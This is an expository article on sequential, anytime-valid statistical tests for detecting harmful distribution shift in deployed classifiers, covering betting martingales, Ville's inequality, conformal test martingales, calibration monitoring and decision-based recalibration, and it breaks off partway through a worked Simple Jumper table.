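# Sequential tests for harmful distribution shift and when to recalibrate a deployed model

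## Why a deployed model needs a test that can be checked continuously

Developers fit a machine-learning model to past data and measure its error rate on other past data before deploying it on new cases. The measured error rate is a good guide only as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. A change in the probability distribution of the inputs and their correct answers is called distribution shift. Some shifts are harmless, but others raise the error rate while the model's apparent confidence stays the same. A sequential test examines incoming cases one by one and raises an alarm once the evidence of change, or of harm, is strong enough. Its chance of a false alarm stays below a stated limit however long the monitoring lasts.

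Suppose a classifier reports a confidence score with each answer. It acts alone when the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. At launch, 5% of the answers on which it acts alone are wrong. The operator accepts a rise of 5 percentage points, to 10%, and calls this rise the tolerance. Later, the data change and the error rate climbs to 25%. The operator wants to learn of this soon, but does not want to halt the classifier every time errors rise by chance for a week.

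### Setting the threshold

The developers choose the threshold using a calibration sample, a set of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a series of hypothesis tests. The developers list candidate thresholds before they look at any calibration answers. For each candidate, they assume that the error rate among accepted cases (those whose confidence clears the threshold) is above the limit, then calculate the probability of seeing as few errors as they observed. If that probability is small enough, they reject the assumption and count the threshold as safe.

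The arithmetic is simplest when the accepted cases contain no errors. If the true error rate were 5% or more, the probability that 59 accepted cases would all be correct is at most 0.95 to the power 59, or about 4.8%. So 59 error-free cases are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a single threshold chosen beforehand keeps the error rate below 5%. Searching through many thresholds requires more data, because each extra candidate adds another chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted probability of wrongly approving a threshold by the number of candidates. For 200 candidates and a permitted probability of 10% overall, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives a requirement of 149 error-free cases.

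Many practitioners skip the correction and take the loosest threshold whose error rate on the calibration sample is below the limit. In Zhou and Wang's synthetic trials, with 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit, thresholds chosen this way led to error rates above the limit on new data 49 to 73% of the time. The certified thresholds never did, but at such a strict limit they accepted almost no cases. With a better classifier and a larger calibration sample, certified thresholds can accept more. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an image classifier that was wrong on 7.08% of all test images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, the best certified rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 2.05% of those. The experiment used one dataset and one training run, but the gap between 2.05% and 5% is typical of such certificates, which leave a margin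 in case the calibration sample understates the error rate.

### The premise behind the guarantee

Such a certificate applies to new cases only if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the next. For an infinite sequence, the difference nearly vanishes. As Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain*, de Finetti's theorem shows that every exchangeable infinite sequence is a mixture of independent ones, as if a distribution were first picked at random and every case were then drawn independently from it.

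*CORA* (2026), which sets a threshold for an AI agent that operates a phone, uses exchangeability in one line of a proof. If the n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, nothing statistically distinguishes the next case from the others, so its expected loss equals the expected average loss over all n + 1 cases.

That step is sound for a threshold fixed in advance. It needs more care when the calibration cases were also used to choose the threshold, because the threshold then depends on them but not on the new case. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a published rule for controlling error among accepted cases fails to keep the error within its limit. The cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which satisfies the exchangeability that the rule's theorem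 assumes. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues avoids this problem by bounding the error rate at all candidate thresholds at once, so the guarantee holds whichever of the safe thresholds is chosen.

Distribution shift breaks the premise itself, and the literature sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves:

- Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays as it was.
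- Under label shift the frequencies of the correct answers change, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before.
- Under concept shift the relation between input and correct answer changes, so that the same input may now call for a different answer.

Real changes need not fit one type. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms.

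Zhou and Wang tested how much a broken premise harms a certified threshold. They simulated six groups of cases that differed in difficulty. When they mixed all six into both the calibration and the test data, two certified rules exceeded their limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules exceeded it in 9 to 30% of trials, against a permitted 10%. The damage came from particular groups. In a related experiment on detecting AI-generated images, with a 20% limit, one rule never failed when the test data included at most one of the three hardest image generators, and failed every time when they included all three.

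Zhou and Wang also tried setting a threshold for each known group separately and deploying the strictest. This reduced failures, but at a 10% limit it cut the share of cases that one rule accepted from 62% to 2%, and it gave no guarantee for groups absent from the calibration data. An operator who wants the classifier to be useful therefore has to monitor it after launch.

### What repeated checks do to an ordinary test

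Repeatedly running an ordinary significance test on a deployed model's error count raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. If the operator runs it every month on fresh cases, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Pooling all the data to date makes successive tests more alike, so this chance grows more slowly, but it still keeps growing.

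Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the effect in a simple simulation. They drew sequences of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and used the normal approximation to compute a lower confidence bound for the mean. At the 10% level they chose, this bound is the sample average minus about 1.28 standard errors. A bound above 0.6 is a false alarm. They considered 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. When they drew new data for each size and checked the bound once, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 10%. They then drew 1,000 full-length sequences, recomputed the bound as the data came in, and tracked the share of sequences that had produced at least one false alarm so far. That share quickly passed 10%. With a bound built by betting, the false alarm rate stayed under 10% in both cases.

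The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sample average's largest deviations from the true mean, measured in standard errors, keep growing without limit, roughly like the square root of 2 log log t after t observations. A lower bound on the true mean that sits a fixed number of standard errors below the sample average will therefore be wrong at some point with probability 1.

Reaching that point can take impractically long when the threshold is strict. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who estimated that reaching three standard errors with reasonable certainty by continuing to sample would take billions of years. At the looser significance levels common in monitoring, false alarms come much sooner. In the simulations of *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a work on online experiments, the false-alarm rate was still more than twice its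 nominal value at 10,000 observations, even under a stopping rule based on a post-hoc power calculation.

Scientists call this problem "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They can avoid it by agreeing not to look at the results early, but many look anyway. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The operator of a deployed model has to look early, because the purpose of monitoring is to detect harmful shift early.

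### Splitting the error budget

An old fix is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm, δ, among all the checks, so that the shares add up to δ. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most δ, because it cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual checks. If the number of checks is unlimited, the shares have to shrink. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two schedules. One halves the share each time, so check i gets δ/2ⁱ. The other shrinks the share more slowly, in proportion to 1/i².

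Both schedules keep the guarantee, but they make real changes hard to detect. Suppose the operator in the 0.6 example checks after every 25 observations with a total budget of 10%. The slower schedule allots about 0.004% to the 40th check, after 1,000 observations, so the bound has to sit about 4 standard errors below the average instead of 1.28. Under the halving schedule, it sits more than 7 standard errors below. That multiple grows about as fast as the standard error shrinks, so more data no longer help, and the bound lies between 0.11 and 0.12 below the average at both the 10th and 40th checks. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the betting bound was tighter than both corrected bounds at every sample size they considered, and it also allowed a check after every observation.

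Splitting the allowed false-alarm probability among the checks is too conservative because it assumes that their false alarms never overlap. The 40th check uses all the data from the 39th, so when one is wrong, the other usually is too. A better method would use a single bound on the probability of a false alarm at any point in the sequence, as betting does.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

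The null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, which for the classifier means that its error rate is still at most 10%. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this hypothesis, one case at a time. Before each case, she chooses a bet whose payoff is never negative and whose expected payoff, if the null hypothesis is true, is no more than her stake. She stakes all her capital each time, and the payoff becomes her capital for the next case. No strategy can be expected to make money if the null hypothesis is true, so the more her capital grows, the stronger the evidence against it.

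The capital Mₜ starts at M₀ = 1, never falls below 0, and satisfies E[Mₜ | the past] = Mₜ₋₁ under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale. If the odds are fair or worse, so that E[Mₜ | the past] ≤ Mₜ₋₁, the process is a test supermartingale.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give a bet that suits the classifier. To bet against the claim that a quantity Z between 0 and 1 has a mean of at most μ, the gambler multiplies her capital by

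1 + λ(Z − μ),

where she picks λ between 0 and 1/μ before she sees Z. Let Z be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let μ be 0.10. With λ = 5/3, a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 2.5 and a right answer multiplies it by 5/6. At an error rate of exactly 10% the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 1, a fair game. At the launch rate of 5% it is about 0.92, and the gambler loses on average. At 25% it is 1.25. Six cases might go like this:

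| Case | Answer | Multiplier | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 2 | wrong | 2.5 | 2.08 |
| 3 | right | 5/6 | 1.74 |
| 4 | right | 5/6 | 1.45 |
| 5 | wrong | 2.5 | 3.62 |
| 6 | wrong | 2.5 | 9.04 |

After a given number of cases, the capital depends only on how many were errors. If 10 of 40 cases are errors, the 25% rate of the harmful shift, the capital is about 40. It falls to about 0.006 if only 2 of the 40 are errors, which is the error rate at launch. This assumes that someone supplies the correct answer for every case soon after the classifier acts.

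The choice of λ affects how fast the capital grows but not the protection against false alarms. If the error rate is exactly 25%, λ = 5/3 is the best choice. The largest permitted value, λ = 10, is a bad choice because a single right answer would permanently reduce the capital to 0. A gambler who does not know how large the shift will be can divide her starting capital among several values of λ and add up the results, because a weighted average of test martingales is also a test martingale if the weights are fixed beforehand.

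### Ville's inequality

The alarm threshold for the capital comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the test runs. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, and at 100 the chance is at most 1%.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof by stopping the game at the first crossing. Suppose the gambler stops when her capital first reaches c, or at case N if that comes sooner. Every bet she made was fair or worse, so her expected capital when she stops is at most 1. She holds at least c if she reached c and at least 0 otherwise, so her expected capital is also at least c times the probability that she reached c by case N. That probability is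 therefore at most 1/c. Since this is true for any N, the same bound holds for the endless game.

This argument doesn't depend on how often anyone looks at the capital. The limit holds even if an operator checks after every case, or stops whenever they like and resumes the next day.

De la Peña and colleagues show that the bound from Ville's inequality can be higher than the actual probability of a false alarm. Suppose that a gambler starts with 1, doubles her money or loses it all on each toss of a fair coin, and the alarm is set at 3. She can pass 3 only by winning twice and landing on 4, which happens with probability 1/4, while the bound is 1/3. The bound is loose because her capital jumps past the threshold, which is called overshoot. In a longer example, which tests a fair coin against one that lands heads 90% of the time, they calculate that the capital reaches 20 within 50 tosses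 of a fair coin with probability 3.5%, while the bound is 5%. An alarm set by Ville's inequality therefore has a somewhat lower false alarm rate than its stated limit, and is a little slower than it could be.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

The claim that the error rate is at most 10% covers countless distributions, and the bet above is fair or unfavourable to the gambler under all of them. For some broader claims, no useful bet of this kind exists. Ramdas and colleagues give exchangeability as an example. If the gambler sees the full data, a bet that is not favourable under any exchangeable distribution cannot gain under any other distribution. One solution is to withhold part of the data from her, as conformal p-values do by showing only how each new case ranks among the earlier ones. Another is to have her play a separate game against each distribution the claim covers, all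 on the same data, and count only the smallest of her fortunes.

The smallest fortune is an e-process, a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that relies only on what has happened so far. Test martingales and test supermartingales are also e-processes, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes. Methods with this property are called anytime-valid because their error guarantee holds no matter how often you check or how you decide when to stop.

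The operator can also use betting to estimate the error rate. This takes a separate game against each candidate rate. At every moment, the operator keeps the candidates for which the wealth in the game has not yet reached 1/δ. The kept candidates give a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size with probability at least 1 − δ. The wealth in the game against the true rate ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the operator is unlikely ever to discard the true rate. The betting bound in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation was of this type.

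Suppose δ is 5% and, for the classifier with 10 errors in 40 cases, every game uses the bet that grows fastest if the true rate is 25%. The games against rates of 11% and below have then passed 20, while the game against 12% stands at about 13. The operator can conclude that the error rate is above 11%, which exceeds the 10% that the tolerance allows. Podkopaev and Ramdas build their monitor for deployed models on this kind of comparison, and they also allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rate at launch.

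## Choosing what the alarm should mean

The bet in the previous section tested the claim that the classifier's error rate is at most 10%. Betting can test other claims, and an alarm is evidence only against the claim the operator chose. A monitor for changes in the data can raise an alarm while the classifier is working well. It can also miss a shift that raised the error rate to 25% before monitoring began. The table lists four null hypotheses.

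| Null hypothesis | What an alarm is evidence of | What the operator needs | What the test cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases are exchangeable | The order of the cases matters, for instance because the data have changed | A score for each case, with or without its correct answer | A shift that was complete before monitoring began |
| The model's calibration is stable | The match between stated probabilities and outcomes has changed | Predicted probabilities and correct answers | Poor calibration that stays the same |
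| Risk is within tolerance | Expected loss has risen by more than the tolerance | Correct answers, a loss and a tolerance | A change in the data that leaves risk within the tolerance |
| The deployed decision is good enough | Another decision would now be better by more than a stated margin | A model of the costs and data on current conditions | A rise in risk that no other decision would avoid |

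The risk hypothesis is the one that suits the operator in the running example. A model's risk is its expected loss, which equals the error rate if a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Podkopaev and Ramdas write the hypothesis as

R_T ≤ R_S + ε,

where the source risk R_S is the risk on data like those used to validate the model, the target risk R_T is the risk on the data it meets in use, and ε is the tolerance. For the classifier, the right-hand side is the 10% limit. A shift that breaks the inequality is harmful, and any other shift is benign. If the data keep drifting, R_T has no single value, so Podkopaev and Ramdas replace it with the running risk, which is the target risk averaged over all cases since monitoring began.

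Large shifts can be benign. In one of their examples, one of two classes falls from 70% to 30% of cases, but the classes are so far apart that a good classifier still separates them. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also uses betting to test for violations of a risk limit, without assuming a particular form of shift.

### Exchangeability compared with risk

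Conformal test martingales, which the next section builds, test exchangeability. They rank each new case's score among the earlier scores and bet that the ranks are not uniform. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried them on simulated data for which they could calculate the true error rate. The data had two overlapping classes, with a quarter of cases in class 1 at launch, and the classifier was the best possible one for that mix. Podkopaev and Ramdas then changed only the share of class 1, which is a label shift. By their formula, the error rate is about 13% at launch and rises by about 2.7 points for every 10 points added to that share. With a tolerance of 5 points, the shift becomes harmful once class 1 makes up about 44% of cases.

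Two simulations placed a sharp, harmful shift early in deployment. In one, class 1 made up 75% of cases from the first monitored case onwards, so the error rate was about 26% throughout. The martingales did not grow, as they should not when the monitored cases are exchangeable. In the other, 100 cases from the launch distribution came before the shifted ones, and only a small fraction of the 50 runs raised an alarm.

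Three more simulations let the mix drift:

- In the slow, benign drift, the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, by 5 points every 75 cases.
- In the slow, harmful drift, it rose at the same pace from 50% to 85%.
- In the sharp, harmful drift, it rose from 10% to 90%, by 20 points every 150 cases.

The martingales consistently detected only the sharp drift. They behaved much the same under the two slow drifts, probably because both raise the error rate by about 9 points. The benign drift raises it from about 9% to 18%, which is roughly the tolerance, and the harmful drift raises it from about 19% to 29%. A martingale compares later cases with earlier cases from the same stream, and by that comparison the two drifts are equally large. Only the harmful drift has an error rate above the tolerance throughout, but the operator needs the error rate at launch to know this, and the martingale does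 not use it.

Vovk and colleagues had argued a year earlier that a suitable score can tie an exchangeability test to accuracy. They trained several models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines. Their score was the prediction error, the true quality minus the predicted quality. The switch reduced a neural network's accuracy the most, and the martingale based on that network's errors also grew fastest. With the alarm set at a capital of 100, the median delay was 55 red wines for the neural network and between 70 and 156 for three other types of model. If a model still predicts well after a moderate change in its inputs, its errors stay much the same and the test raises no alarm. Vovk and colleagues consider this sensible, since such a model needs no retraining. A score based only on each wine's distance to the nearest training example, without its true quality, raised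 the alarm sooner, after a median of 29 red wines.

These findings are compatible. The wine experiments show that an exchangeability test with an error-based score can respond quickly to an abrupt loss of accuracy, but they cover only one dataset and one change, and each martingale had 1,000 white wines to compare with the red ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas allowed at most 100 cases from before the shift, which probably explains some of the missed alarms, so their simulations don't show that such tests are slow in general. The simulations do show that an exchangeability alarm isn't proof of harm and that its absence isn't proof of safety. This is still true with an error-based score, because the operator can't set how much extra error to tolerate. The alarm could go off whether the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 8% or falls from 5% to 2%.

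Exchangeability is still the right hypothesis to test when any change matters, for example when the operator relies on a certificate whose proof assumes it. It is also one of the few options when correct answers are unavailable. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted conformal martingales, which are meant to adapt to mild or benign shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

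### Stable calibration

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. This matters to an operator who acts on the probabilities. For example, a classifier might act alone only when its confidence is above 90%. If its scores stay calibrated at every level of confidence, at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, however hard the incoming cases become, because the classifier defers more of the hard ones.

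*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, a test for changes in calibration. It uses the probability integral transform, or PIT, which is the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If a model gives an 80% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be 20 degrees or less, and the temperature is 20, the PIT value is 0.8. The PIT values of a calibrated model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When predictions are too narrow, more values fall near 0 and 1, and when they are too wide, more fall near the middle.

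PITMonitor tests the null hypothesis that the PIT values are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which need not be uniform. A model whose overconfidence has not changed since launch therefore raises no alarm, and developers have to check by other means that its initial calibration was good. PITMonitor is in effect an exchangeability test that uses the PIT value as its score. It ranks each new PIT value among the earlier ones, betting that the rank will fall where past ranks have concentrated. It also spreads its capital over possible starting times for the change, as explained in the section on alarm levels.

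Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within the 5% limit, and detected the drift in all the others. Its average delay depended strongly on the kind of drift. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, an established detector that compares averages over a window of adjustable length.

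| Drift | Mean delay of PITMonitor, in cases | Mean delay of ADWIN, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all features | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all features | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

Under local drift, the first step changes the outcomes in only part of the input space, so most PIT values look normal and the evidence builds up slowly. The changed cases also join the history that PITMonitor compares new cases against, which weakens the signal further. A long stable period before the change can delay the alarm too. An operator who fears a shift within one small group of users could run a separate monitor on that group.

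ADWIN detected all three drifts faster than PITMonitor and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%. However, its guarantee covers a single window, so the chance of a false alarm keeps growing as the stream gets longer, and the 0.9% applies only to 2,500 normal cases. PITMonitor's limit on the chance of a false alarm holds however long the stream runs. Farran also argues that PITMonitor can detect changes in calibration that leave accuracy unchanged, but the experiments did not isolate such a change.

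An alarm from PITMonitor may also mean that calibration has improved. Farran suggests comparing histograms of the PIT values from before and after the change to see whether calibration improved or worsened. Conversely, risk can rise without an alarm. If the inputs become harder to predict and the model widens its predictions by the right amount, the PIT values remain uniform while the errors grow.

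### A decision that is still good enough

A harmful rise in risk does not by itself show that the operator should act differently. Suppose a wrong answer costs $20 and a human review costs $6. If the classifier's error rate on accepted cases rises from 5% at launch to 25%, the average cost of letting it act alone rises from $1 to $5 per case. If the errors are spread evenly over the accepted cases, this is still cheaper than review. Now suppose the error rate on accepted cases stays at 5%, but the error rate on deferred cases falls from 50% to 10%. The average cost of accepting a deferred case would then fall from $10 to $2, so the operator should lower the threshold, even though a monitor of the accepted cases would show no change.

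Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, test for this directly. Their method, RADAR, estimates the optimality gap, which is the expected cost of the current decision minus the lowest expected cost of any permitted decision under current conditions. The null hypothesis is that this gap is no larger than a chosen tolerance. RADAR splits the recent data at random into two parts, uses one to find the best alternative decision, and compares the costs of the current and alternative decisions on the other. Evaluating the alternative on the same data used to choose it would bias the comparison in its favor.

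Zheng and colleagues designed RADAR for organisations that have never written down how they weigh one cost against another. RADAR first infers the weights that would make the original decision the best one for the original data. Sometimes several sets of weights fit equally well but lead to different conclusions about whether the decision is still adequate, and more data on current conditions cannot resolve the difference. An operator who knows the costs, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

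In one experiment, photographs of fashion items stood for units of demand, and the decision was how to divide capacity among clothing, footwear and accessories. Replacing some garments with other kinds of clothing changed the images but not the best division. At the strongest such shift reported in detail, a test for any change in the data raised an alarm in all 50 trials, and RADAR in 6%. Another shift changed the best division but had little effect on the cost of the existing one. In those trials, a risk monitor raised an alarm 4% of the time, while RADAR did so 68% of the time, about as often as the test for any change.

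RADAR was also applied to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 until March 2019. The test for any change in the data was above its alarm threshold at every review, while RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016. The plan adopted in 2019 reduced the imbalance in workload between zones by 43%, so a better plan existed by then. That improvement makes the alarm plausible, but this is a single case examined in hindsight, and nobody knows the true optimality gap in 2016, so it doesn't show that the alarm came at the right time.

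RADAR's guarantee is weaker than those of the betting methods. The operator fixes the number of reviews in advance and splits the error budget equally among them. Even then, the limit on false alarms is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate with more data per review. The guarantee does not cover extra, unplanned reviews. This may be acceptable for decisions that an organisation revisits on a fixed schedule, such as a police districting plan, but it is less suited to a classifier that someone checks every day.

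### When normal data are not exchangeable

Exchangeability can fail even when there has been no harmful shift. Suppose the classifier gets 2% of its answers wrong by day and 12% at night, when harder cases come in, and 70% of cases arrive by day. The error rate over each full day is then 5%, the same as at launch. But errors cluster at night, so the order of the cases matters and they are not exchangeable. Exchangeability can also fail when neighbouring cases depend on each other, for instance when one customer submits several similar requests in a row.

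Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal test martingale to monitor time-series forecasting models while a separate program kept correcting the forecasts. The monitor had a nominal false alarm limit of 5%, but it raised an alarm in all 135 runs. The runs covered five public data streams, each with three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the system. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality would have limited the expected number of runs with an alarm to about 7. The same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable scores, so the betting code alone does not explain the alarms.

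The figure of 135 does not by itself prove that the alarms were false. Han and Qu added no errors to the data, but they did not claim that the streams were free of real change. *The Premise Is the Problem*, a follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), isolates one cause of false alarms in a simulation without drift. The model issues a new forecast at every time step, and each forecast covers the next 96 steps. The monitor therefore scores two successive forecasts against 95 of the same values, and one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. The martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the simulation drew fresh noise for every forecast, but in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared their noise, as they do in practice. The scorer knew the true model in both cases.

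Such scores are not exchangeable. If they were, the first and second would have the same joint distribution as the first and ninety-seventh. But the first and ninety-seventh are independent because they share no observed values, whereas the first and second share 95 values and are dependent.

The alarms in the real streams had causes besides overlap. When Han and colleagues scored each step of the forecast horizon separately, which removes the direct overlap, many runs still raised an alarm. All 45 runs on the errors of the original forecasting models, with no program correcting them, also raised an alarm. The electricity data also had a weekly cycle. Even with a stricter nominal limit of one in a million, the martingale crossed the alarm level in all 90 runs they tested.

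Using only every 96th score removes the overlap, which restores the guarantee in the simulation where the scorer knows the true model. On the real streams, 3 to 4% of thinned sequences crossed, compared with 63 to 67% of unbroken blocks with the same number of scores. This comparison carries no guarantee, because other kinds of dependence remain, and 13 to 19% of the thinned weather sequences still crossed. Thinning also slows the monitor, which gets new evidence only once every 96 steps.

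Dependence between cases can still cause false alarms when the test monitors risk instead of exchangeability. The bet against a 10% error rate is fair only if the chance of an error, given everything that came before, is at most 10%. Suppose a faulty upload sends the classifier four copies of one hard case and it gets all four wrong. Each error multiplies the gambler's capital by 2.5, so the four errors take it from 1 to about 39, past an alarm threshold of 20. The operator can avoid this by treating the four copies as a single case, and more generally by betting on the average loss of each group of related cases.

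### Replaying past data in two orders

An operator can look for these problems before relying on a monitor. The check uses the fact, noted by Vovk and colleagues, that randomly permuting a dataset makes it exchangeable:

1. Choose a past period in which an audit or some other evidence shows that the classifier worked normally.
2. Run the monitor over that period in the original order, with the settings planned for deployment.
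3. Shuffle the cases at random, run the monitor again, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the monitor compares new cases with earlier normal data, include those data in the shuffle.

For an exchangeability test with a 5% limit, no more than about 5% of the shuffled runs should raise an alarm. A much higher share suggests a fault in the monitor or in the program that produces its scores. The operator shuffles the cases and recomputes the scores, because shuffling saved scores would test only the betting. In another simulation by Han and colleagues, the complete system raised an alarm in all 60 runs on shuffled data. The program that corrected the forecasts was still learning how noisy the data were, so its scores rose steadily regardless of the order of the cases. With that learning switched off, 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm.

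If the monitor raises no alarm on shuffled data but does in the original order, the order of the cases is responsible. The cause could be a daily cycle, dependence between neighbouring cases or a real drift that the audit missed. Shuffling only within each day or week helps to separate these causes because it removes short patterns and keeps slow changes. Han and colleagues similarly shuffled forecast errors within blocks. On one stream of transformer temperatures, every run raised an alarm in the original order, and none did after shuffling within blocks of 192 steps or more. On the traffic stream, alarms persisted.

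An operator who finds a harmless cycle can compare night cases only with earlier night cases, or bet once a day on the day's average loss, and then rerun the replay with the new settings. A replay without alarms is reassuring only about patterns in the chosen period, so a month of spring data cannot show how the monitor will behave over the Christmas holidays.

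## Testing whether new data still resemble the old: conformal test martingales

The exchangeability monitors in the previous section all build on the conformal test martingale, which handles each new case in five steps:

1. Compute a conformity score, a number saying how well the case fits what the model expects.
2. Rank this score among the scores of all cases so far.
3. Turn the rank into a conformal p-value between 0 and 1.
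4. Look up what a bet, placed before the case arrived, pays for that p-value.
5. Multiply the capital by the payoff.

The operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches a level set by Ville's inequality, such as 100 for a false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2003) introduced the method in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line*. Their test could process images one at a time, whereas most earlier tests needed a complete batch of single-number observations. They tried it on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) describes a run on this dataset in which the capital grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸ over 9,298 images. Vovk judged the evidence strong enough by about the 2,400th image to make retraining a digit classifier desirable. When the same images came in random order, the capital ended at 0.0142.

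### From scores to p-values

Write α₁, …, αₙ for the scores of the first n cases. The conformal p-value of the newest case is

pₙ = (number of scores below αₙ + θₙ × number of scores equal to αₙ) / n,

where θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The second count includes the new case itself, so it is at least 1.

Suppose the score is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The first four cases score 0.92, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.85, and the fifth scores 0.75. One earlier score is lower than 0.75 and only the new score equals it, so the p-value is (1 + θ)/5, a random number between 0.2 and 0.4. A run of small p-values would mean that new cases fit the model worse than old ones.

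The random number matters most when a score takes few values. Suppose the score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and 50 of the first 1,000 answers are wrong. The p-value of the newest of these answers falls at random between 0.95 and 1 if the answer is wrong, and between 0 and 0.95 if it is right.

The model behind the scores must not have trained on the cases it scores. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so even normal new cases would look strange by comparison. Developers therefore begin the ranking with a calibration sample kept out of training, which also gives the first new case many scores to be compared with. In the original method, each case's score depended on all the other cases, so every score had to be recomputed whenever a new case arrived. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues,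 2017) instead scores each case once, against a fixed training set.

### Why the p-values are uniform and independent

Three cases are enough to show the argument. If their scores all differ, one is low, one is middle and one is high, and they can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Rank of the second score among the first two | Rank of the third score among all three |
|---|---|---|
| low, middle, high | 2 | 3 |
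| low, high, middle | 2 | 2 |
| middle, low, high | 1 | 3 |
| middle, high, low | 2 | 1 |
| high, low, middle | 1 | 2 |
| high, middle, low | 1 | 1 |

If the cases are exchangeable, all six orders are equally likely. Each possible pair of ranks appears exactly once in the table, so the third score is equally likely to rank first, second or third, whatever the second score's rank. The same counting works for any number of cases, because n scores have as many orders of arrival as possible sequences of ranks. The random number θ then spreads each rank evenly over its own slice of the interval from 0 to 1. The p-values are therefore uniform and independent.

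This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the data or the quality of the model. A poor score doesn't cause extra false alarms, but a test that uses one may never detect a shift. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, points out that even a constant satisfies the definition of a score. A constant score makes every case a tie, so the p-values depend only on random tie-breaking and stay uniform through any shift.

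### The Simple Jumper

A betting function gives the factor that multiplies the gambler's capital for each possible p-value. It is never negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, so the game is fair if the p-values are uniform. The gambler may choose a new function before each case, using only earlier p-values. If she also looked at the scores, the next p-value might not be uniform given what she knows, and the guarantee would fail.

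Vovk and colleagues use three linear functions of the form

1 + e(p − 0.5), with e = −1, 0 or 1.

The function with e = −1 bets on small p-values, the one with e = 1 bets on large ones, and the one with e = 0 does not bet. Their algorithm, the Simple Jumper, keeps an account for each. It starts with C₋₁ = C₀ = C₁ = 1/3 and a total of C = 1, then repeats three steps for each new p-value p:

1. Replace each account Cₑ with 0.99 Cₑ + (0.01/3) C.
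2. Multiply each account Cₑ by 1 + e(p − 0.5).
3. Set C to C₋₁ + C₀ + C₁. This total is the capital.

The first step takes 1% of the capital in each account (the jump rate) and divides the total equally among the accounts. Without this step, a long run of small p-values would nearly empty the account that bets on large ones, and the Jumper would respond slowly if the p-values later became large. Because the Jumper bets in both directions, reversing the sign of the score doesn't affect how well it works.

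Four cases might go like this:

| Case | p-value | Betting on small | Not betting | Betting on large | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.558 | 0.333 | 0.161 | 1.053 |
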